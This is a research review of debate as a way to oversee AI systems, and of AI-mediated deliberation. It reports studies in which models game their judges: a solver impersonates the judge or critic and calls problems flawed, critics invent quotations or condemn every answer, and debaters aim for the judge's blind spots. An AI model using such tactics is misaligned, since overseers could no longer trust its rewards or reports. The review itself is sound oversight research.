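- **Anchoring:** The speaker keeps returning to the picture of events given in their opening speech.
- **Verbosity:** The speaker uses more words and adds a further supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** The speaker relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
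- **Jargon:** The speaker uses legal or forensic language that adds no information.

Each technique appeared equally often on the culprit's side and on the innocent suspect's side, so the experiment could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a technique and 49.7% when its opponent did. Liu and colleagues report half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the side using the technique.

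The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. It is also unclear how much the techniques helped compared with plain debate, because the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts with no manipulation, slightly more than when it used a technique itself. Only 72 people read the plain debates, so this figure could easily be off by ten points. The verbose arguments also included an extra reason, and a judge isn't necessarily wrong to give weight to a relevant reason.

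Six AI models judged every version of the debates, and Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical wordy or jargon-filled argument. But a debater trained against an AI judge would also learn to use whatever sways that judge, so the selection makes the experiment more relevant to training.

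Liu and colleagues also left the other side's speeches unchanged, to keep everything else the same, so the opponent could not tell the judge that a speaker had offered a false choice or hidden a weak point behind technical terms. The experiment therefore measures how well judges resist such techniques on their own, not how well they do when an opponent exposes them.

Participants were poor at noticing the techniques. About 55% reported biased debating in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than other participants did (48% of the time versus 63%). They were no better at finding the culprit, presumably because the manipulated side was right as often as it was wrong.

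Speaking order appeared to have an even larger effect. Participants found the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories instead of the order.

### Average gains and open weaknesses

Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate, and Liu and colleagues found that style can move verdicts towards either side. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared judges' answers before and after ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues did not ask for an answer beforehand, so their study does not show whether debate helped. Their participants were right in only about 52% of manipulated debates, but they might have done worse without any debate.

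Suppose the honest side wins 58% of plain debates, and manipulative rhetoric raises the chance of winning by nine percentage points for whichever side uses it. If only the dishonest side uses it, the honest side wins 49%. If both do, the effects may roughly cancel out. A debater who wants to win has a reason to use rhetoric whichever answer it defends, but it also has a reason to defend the right answer, since that raises its chance of winning from 42% to 58%. On a subject where being right adds only a few points, a dishonest debater with better rhetoric would usually win.

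Organisers can control some of this. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, which leaves little room for verbosity. They also had both debaters write at the same time and showed the arguments in both orders, so neither side could benefit from its position overall. Fallacies and jargon are harder to exclude by rule because somebody has to recognise them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only 8% of the people who read debates with either technique identified both which side used it and what that side was doing. An opponent who was free to respond might have helped the others recognise it.

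## AI judges and training on debate

Training by debate needs far more verdicts than people can supply. In *Research update: RL on debate games*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran 512 debates in each training step. At that rate, 100 steps produce 51,200 debates, which would take one person more than 4,000 hours to judge at five minutes each. Developers therefore use a language model as the judge, ideally after checking its verdicts against human ones on a small sample.

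### How a model learns to fool its judge

Reward hacking can start with a change of tone. Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics problems, 70 of them correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The model then learns to write in an authoritative tone, and the judge accepts all 70 correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The model's score, the number of answers accepted, rises from 69 to 94, but it still solves only 70 problems. Its accuracy may start to fall if improving its tone raises the score more than improving its mathematics.

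Kenton and colleagues detect it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with an answer key:

(*AD* − *BC*) / √((*A* + *B*)(*A* + *C*)(*D* + *B*)(*D* + *C*))

Here the judge accepts *A* correct answers and *B* wrong ones, and rejects *C* correct answers and *D* wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. In the example, the coefficient falls from 0.69 to 0.39.

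A simpler measure is the advantage of telling the truth, which is how much more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. In the example, this advantage shrinks from 70 percentage points (90% versus 20%) to 20 (100% versus 80%).

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*VeRA* (2026) compares a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate procedure on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. The single judge accepted 52% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones, averaged over three runs. The debate procedure accepted 64% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, which widened the gap from 34 points to 62. But debate used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

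Earlier results were less consistent. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, examines when debate works. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the usual one because the proposer never has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

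The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The table also shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some of their own checking.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
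|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This improvement is more valuable for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

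In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the program supposedly failed. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges often summarised its objections without checking them. Neither condition held in those two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough by itself. Elasky and colleagues also identified the conditions from only five pairings.

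A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' online account, pointed out that each judge came from the same family of models as its debaters. A critic from another family might notice errors that models in the judge's family all miss, and the researchers said they would test this. In a June 2026 update, which added mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal described the threshold for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge. That would change the advice to developers, because a capable judge can still have a critic no better than itself.

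Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first response. One independent critique may therefore be enough when a developer only wants a verdict on an existing answer. Training could change this, because a critic whose reward depends on winning may learn to make false objections that need a rebuttal.

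### Training with a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate. An earlier attempt had produced no significant improvement. In the 2024 study, debaters had to defend assigned answers to questions about long texts, and the assigned answer was wrong half of the time.

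In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead studied whether debate makes the trained model itself more accurate. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. This judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not learn during training. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

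The researchers compared this with training Alice alone against the same judge, and with rewarding her directly from the answer key.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice and the AI judge | 72.6% |
| Alice, Bob and the AI judge | 74.7% |
| Alice and the answer key | 77.3% |

Adding Bob produced a two-point gain, closing about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the answer key. More importantly, it kept Alice's accuracy near its peak afterwards and kept the judge reliable for much longer. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge became less reliable. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that still works if they train past that point.

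Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice also learned to declare problems flawed, which she occasionally did in the debate runs too.

Part of the difference may come from slower learning. The researchers used a quarter of the learning rate in the debate runs to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. She therefore had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps, although this does not obviously explain her higher peak. The researchers pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. That estimate is overconfident because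 it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy. When training used a fifth of the problems, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. The researchers suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

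### What the critic learned

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. The judge favoured long critiques, so in early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

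Instructions did not make Bob honest. One version of them told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. His reward still depended on Alice losing, though, so he later rarely conceded. He found real gaps in her reasoning, but he also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

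Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge, which could not reason before it answered and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. He began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. She also started using capital letters and accusing Bob. With the stronger judge, replies made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding.

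In another experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob. He learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the frozen judge of the right verdict. Liu and colleagues observe that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, so a better critic may help little unless the judge also improves.

### A run in which the judge got worse

Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B for both roles and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as one of two judges. With the weaker judge, the proposer's final accuracy was between the levels reached by training without a critic and training with an answer key. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge became much less reliable after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

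The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

The proposer kept improving even when the judge rejected most of its correct work, probably because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 75% of wrong ones. If the critic lowers these rates to 20% and 5%, correct solutions still have a 15-point advantage, so training still favours them. Once the judge rejects everything, correct solutions lose that advantage and the proposer can no longer learn from the comparison.

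Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only when the judge rejected a solution. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. These rules cannot be the whole explanation, because Bob had the same incentive and the last word in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge remained fairly reliable.

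Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less to gain from getting better at mathematics. The DeepMind study also used a more capable judge and much shorter critiques. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several hundred words, and report results from one random seed. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but the early DeepMind runs without word limits suggest that critique length mattered.

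It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In the DeepMind study, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. They simulated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best, which can only select behaviour the model already shows fairly often, so their critics may never have needed to adapt to the unusual tricks that long training can produce. Their experiments did support adding rounds of debate when the proposer had begun to exploit the judge.

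### Steering a debate towards the judge's blind spots

Word limits remove one weakness, but debaters can look for others. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that debaters can steer debates towards questions the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues say that Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win debates that work by splitting claims into smaller ones.

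In the debate about the council's invoices, for example, Alice could confine her error to a handwritten invoice that the councillor would misread. Even a judge who is right about 99% of randomly picked claims will reach the wrong verdict if the argument's only false claim is one the judge gets wrong. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. The debater can learn to exploit such mistakes without understanding the judge's psychology, because training rewards whatever works.

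In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Majority voting amplifies mistakes that jurors share, and a debater who can choose the claim will look for one that most of them misjudge. A jury therefore helps only if it misjudges fewer claims than a single judge would. The panels in Carro and colleagues' experiments do not settle how well juries would work against such debaters, because the debaters argued assigned statements and could not choose claims to suit the panel.

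In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to address these errors through the design of the protocol. He starts with a procedure that asks people many small questions and would take too many resources to run in full. Developers would design it to tolerate wrong answers to some unknown fraction ε of those questions, for instance by making each conclusion rest on several different ones. Debate would then serve only to avoid running the whole procedure. The commenter Wei Dai asked how to choose ε, which matters because the protection may fail if people are wrong more often than the designers assumed, or if their mistakes are concentrated in the questions that decide the outcome.

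### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured models' beliefs before the debates, because a debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer. They asked four models about 300 scenarios involving moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed the same when the wording changed. Before some of the debates, they described a judge likely to disagree with the model, then let the model choose its side. The models often chose the judge's side over their own, but they rarely chose against their own view when they had no description of the judge.

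In the debates that followed, all four models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' opinions. When both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge gave the same answer to a given dilemma about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. A debater arguing for its own belief may often have been arguing for the judge's belief too.

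When another model compared individual arguments without seeing the debate, it rated those that contradicted the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. A developer who rewarded well-written arguments could therefore favour insincere ones. The models' readiness to take the judge's side is more worrying for the original proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers and users eventually see only the opening answer. If a system learns to guess what the judge already thinks, training may reward it for giving that answer before any debate begins.

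### What a safety case needs besides accurate verdicts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* aims to show that debate training can limit the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, or contrary to its developers' intentions. The argument depends on good human judgement, a solution to obfuscated arguments, a guarantee that the model has explored its options, and continued training after release.

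The guarantee about exploration is necessary because training can reinforce only what a model tries. Suppose two copies of a model both avoid mentioning a certain kind of flaw. Either could win by mentioning it, but if neither ever does, the judge never rewards the behaviour. Developers would need evidence that no untried strategy would get much more reward than the model's current one. Researchers have suggested ways to get such evidence but do not yet know whether any will work.

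Kenton and colleagues tested a milder problem by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer", but training with a reward for winning overcame the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about as high as usual. A model that deliberately avoided the behaviour its trainers wanted would be a harder test, because it would give them fewer good answers to reward.

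Continued training is meant to correct the model if it starts to behave differently in use. Because the correction comes after the bad outputs, the argument applies only to low-stakes work. If one output in a thousand is misaligned and the model completes 10,000 tasks a day, developers should expect ten bad outputs daily. They can tolerate this if each one wastes an afternoon and they can correct the model later, but not if a single output could disable the systems that monitor the model. Even for low-stakes work, UK AISI considers all the main debate protocols insufficient in at least some way.

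### Questions without an answer key

In the DeepMind study, the judge ruled on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. This made accuracy easy to measure but gave up some of debate's theoretical efficiency. Even if Bob finds a bad step, the final answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem again to be sure. A specific objection could settle more on questions about the reasoning itself, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

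Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can run the program to check. But even if a critic is right that a research plan overlooks a confounding factor, the judge still has to decide how much the oversight matters, and a debater can exploit any bias in that decision.

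The results on mathematics and code therefore probably extend best to questions where the whole answer is hard to assess but individual objections are easy to check. Elasky and colleagues regard even this as an untested hypothesis. UK AISI has called for benchmarks on tasks without a uniquely verifiable solution, such as giving research advice. Until these exist, developers could hold back a small set of cases that experts have settled and test the judge on them throughout training. A fall in the judge's accuracy would reveal hacking that does not show up in the rewards, but only on questions similar to those the experts have settled.

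## AI discussion and AI-mediated deliberation without a judge

Several AI models can answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A group of people can do much the same with an AI system as mediator. In both settings, no participant has to defend an assigned answer and no judge decides, so the exchange can improve accuracy only if participants revise their answers toward the correct one.

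### Copies of a model that read each other's answers

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT answer the same question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and wrote a new one. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although it is closer to the two engineers' discussion than to a judged debate.

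One question was about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered that the chest held 225 gems. After reading another copy's working, it changed its answer to 560 and then to the correct 595.

On arithmetic problems, a single copy of the model was right 67% of the time, a majority vote among three copies 69%, and three copies that had discussed the problem 82%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The difference between voting and discussion on school mathematics could be due to chance, but the arithmetic result suggested that discussion can improve accuracy in a way that voting cannot.

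### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of the improvement credited to debate among AI agents comes from voting. Their mathematical model resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with three balls marked with the right answer and two marked with a wrong one. Each agent draws a ball, announces its answer and puts the ball back. Every agent then adds a matching ball to its own urn for each announcement, including its own.

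On average, three of the five announced answers are right, so an urn that started with three right balls out of five ends up with six out of ten, and the share stays at 60%. The share rises to 80% if all five answers are right and falls to 30% if none are, but these changes cancel out over many questions. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from.

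A majority vote is right more often than a single agent. If the five agents vote on their first announcements, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they discuss once, draw again and then vote, the figure falls to 66.7%, because they have all added the same balls and now tend to be right or wrong together.

The agents in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. The copy that said 225 would have been as likely to persuade a copy that said 595 as to be persuaded by it. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents cannot tell good reasons from bad ones. We need experiments to find out whether real models can.

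Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best of nine versions of discussion, and 76.9% for a vote on the first answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting used only the five initial answers, while even the shortest discussions added two rounds of revision. Discussion was more accurate than voting on some sets, including medical questions. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the formal model predicts.

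They also tried keeping any answer that was correct, which requires knowing the correct answers. In one version of discussion, this raised accuracy on logic questions from 50% to 68%. A practical substitute was to have agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised the accuracy of discussion with Qwen2.5-7B to 76.3% at best, still slightly below the plain vote.

### What shared errors do to a vote

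Voting has its own weakness, which is that it helps less when voters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each voter is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. In the middle column below, voters make mistakes independently. In the last column, they all copy one voter's answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, so the correlation between any two voters' correctness is 0.5.

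| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 21 | 97% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, five voters are worth 1.7 and no number of voters is worth more than two. The study measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between answers sampled from the same model, largely because some questions are hard for the model every time.

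Using different models helps only to a limited extent because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

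A vote is more likely to pick a wrong answer when the voters who are wrong agree with each other. If 40% of voters are right and the rest split evenly over three wrong options, the right answer wins with 40% against 20% for each of the others. If the rest all choose the same wrong option, that option wins 60% to 40%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something close to the second case. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

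### When discussion beats a vote

Discussion could in principle recover those lost answers, if the models in the majority recognised that a minority had the better argument. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, express the gain over voting as

*HR* + *NI* − *VL*.

Here *V* is the share of questions the vote gets right, and discussion makes a fraction *L* of these wrong. *H* is the share the vote gets wrong although some agent has the right answer, and discussion corrects a fraction *R* of these. *N* is the share on which no agent has the right answer, and discussion leads to the right answer on a fraction *I* of these.

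Suppose that out of 100 questions the vote gets 70 right, a minority of agents has the answer to 20 more, and no agent has the answer to the other 10. If discussion recovers 40% of the 20, solves 10% of the 10 and turns 5% of the 70 from right to wrong, it adds 8 + 1 − 3.5 = 5.5 correct answers. If it turns 15% of the 70 wrong, it loses 1.5 overall. When agents already do well, even a small share of spoiled answers can outweigh the gains from discussion.

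Zhao and colleagues found that discussion among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 of the model's answers. Most of that lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy was 50% with discussion and 30% with the vote. On the other seven sets, the lead averaged 0.8 percentage points. An older model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained almost nothing from discussion.

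*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs improve on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be right. In the urn example, if right answers count double, the average share of right balls rises from 60% to 68% in one round. If wrong answers are the confident ones and count double, it falls to 51%. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that have learned in training to criticise answers in a way that favours the truth.

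### When discussion adds cost or false agreement

The broadest comparison so far slightly favours voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models and compared a three-round discussion among three agents with a vote among nine separate answers, so both methods produced nine responses. Averaged over four kinds of question, a single agent scored 80.4%, discussion 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Discussion processed 3.4 times as much text as the vote because agents reread each other's answers. For teams of different models, discussion also scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models.

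Almost all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when agents read each other's answers once, then stayed flat. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had exceeded some models' context windows without any warning. After they corrected this, discussion went from 1.8 points behind voting to roughly even with it, so researchers who missed the problem in earlier studies may have underrated discussion.

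*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of reading other agents' responses from the effect of thinking again. Three copies of a model either discussed a question or each reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds. Discussion beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for two models and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after discussion than after reconsidering alone, depending on the model.

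On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous adopted the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Agreement among three models after a discussion is therefore worth little more than one opinion.

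The reasoning in another agent's message accounted for about 69% of its influence on Qwen3.5-9B, and the bare answer accounted for the rest, so the copies were not simply adopting the most common answer. However, when this model changed its answer after reading others, Batra and colleagues could read off the new answer before it had written any reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 22% for copies reconsidering alone. After a discussion, a model may therefore decide on its answer before it writes the explanation that appears to justify it.

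These experiments used small models, with at most 10 billion parameters in Batra and colleagues' study. The strongest models of late 2026 may be better at recognising a correct minority argument, but they also make fewer mistakes for discussion to correct.

### How the Habermas Machine mediates between people

When people disagree about public policy, there is often no correct answer for a vote to find, and organisers may want a statement that everyone can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine to write one. It works with small groups, usually of five, and takes about 15 minutes per question:

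1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects a winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
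5. Participants rate and rank the statements they see, and the group's favourite goes back to them for written criticism.
6. The system drafts new statements using the criticisms, and participants rank these too. Finally they choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting method in step 4 compares candidates in pairs. Suppose two residents most want to close a bridge to lorries, two most want to keep it open, and one prefers a 30-tonne limit. The limit is the other four's second choice. It has the fewest first choices, but it wins because it beats each of the other options by three votes to two. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that this simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

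### What the experiments measured

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups each saw statements by the Habermas Machine and by a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The researchers chose the mediators at random from the participants, trained them, and offered them a bonus for winning. The result therefore doesn't show that the machine outperforms professional mediators.

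Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Participants preferred revised statements to the originals about two thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, people also preferred revised statements to new ones written without the criticisms, which showed that the criticisms were partly responsible for the preference.

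Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after mediation, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 other people who read and rated each other's opinions without mediation. Human mediators seemed to increase agreement about as much when their statements won, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

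The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of groups on average, and their opinions had an estimated weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, based on an analysis of the wording. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. On about five of nine questions, the groups' opinions shifted in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the leaning of the statements caused these shifts, although the data could not rule out a modest effect.

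None of these measures tests whether anyone's views became more accurate or better justified. The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such events normally include, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. If the bridge can safely carry only 20 tonnes, the 30-tonne compromise is dangerous no matter how many residents endorse it.

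### Objections to automated consensus

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but has doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy to reach their own understanding. Users of the Habermas Machine write only to the machine, although Habermas himself thought that people had to talk to each other.

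In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the design narrows what counts as politics and gives people a secondary role. The residents supply opinions and criticisms, while the system decides which compromises to show them. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a remaining disagreement. This defence is reasonable, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret, since a high rating could mean "I agree" or "that is a fair summary".

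People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join deliberation if AI would facilitate it. They were reacting to a description and had not seen what such a system writes.

*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf because they have limited time to read and respond themselves. This saves effort but gives people fewer chances to notice that they have been misunderstood. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) simulate the people a policy would affect and report unresolved disagreement as a finding. They warn that officials should not treat the output as a consultation of the population.

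### Who decides which arguments people see

A mediator can influence a discussion through what it selects or leaves out, even if it invents nothing. Suppose residents submit 100 arguments about the bridge, and each voter has time to read five. Thirty say in different words that lorries have always used it, and one cites a failed load test. If software picks five at random for each voter, only about one voter in twenty will see the load test. If it picks the most popular arguments, perhaps nobody will. A summary can also lose the detail by turning "the load test failed at 25 tonnes" into "some residents worry about safety", which leaves readers no specific claim to check. In a judged debate, an opponent would have a reason to restore the missing detail.

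Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, propose that a published rule should select the arguments voters see in binding public votes. Their rule uses only public records of who endorsed each argument and which arguments rebut or reinforce others, and doesn't interpret the text. Anyone can redo the calculation to check why a voter saw a particular list. Voters can also change how much weight the rule gives to different links.

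Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated runs. They measured what share of the available reasons each list covered, how early those reasons appeared, and how much endorsement the selected arguments had. When every submitted argument gave genuine reasons, the rule covered no more of them than a random selection did, but it placed them earlier in the list. When some submissions gave no reasons, the rule covered more of the available reasons than a random selection did.

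The rule remained vulnerable to organised campaigns. When a coalition flooded the simulation with arguments of one kind, coverage fell from 81% to 34% if all links had equal weight, and to 44% if the rule adjusted for the number of authors.

These simulations measure only exposure, not whether real people would read the arguments, understand them or vote more wisely. An argument with many endorsements may also be false. Syed and colleagues argue that a mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is unsuitable for a binding vote, just as an accurate but uncheckable vote count would be. They do not claim that their rule produces better decisions than the Habermas Machine. Their argument is weaker for a non-binding consultation. Even there, the Habermas Machine's published voting method explains only part of the outcome, because participants cannot check why the machine drafted certain statements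 or predicted certain rankings.

### How to test whether mediation improves judgement

Researchers could use factual questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will soon settle. Before a council tests a bridge, for example, residents could each estimate the probability that it will pass. The researchers would randomly assign groups to AI mediation, to reading each other's opinions, or to thinking alone for the same length of time, and everyone would then give a second estimate. Mediation would have improved judgement if the mediated groups' final estimates were more accurate than those of the other groups and than a simple average of their own first estimates.

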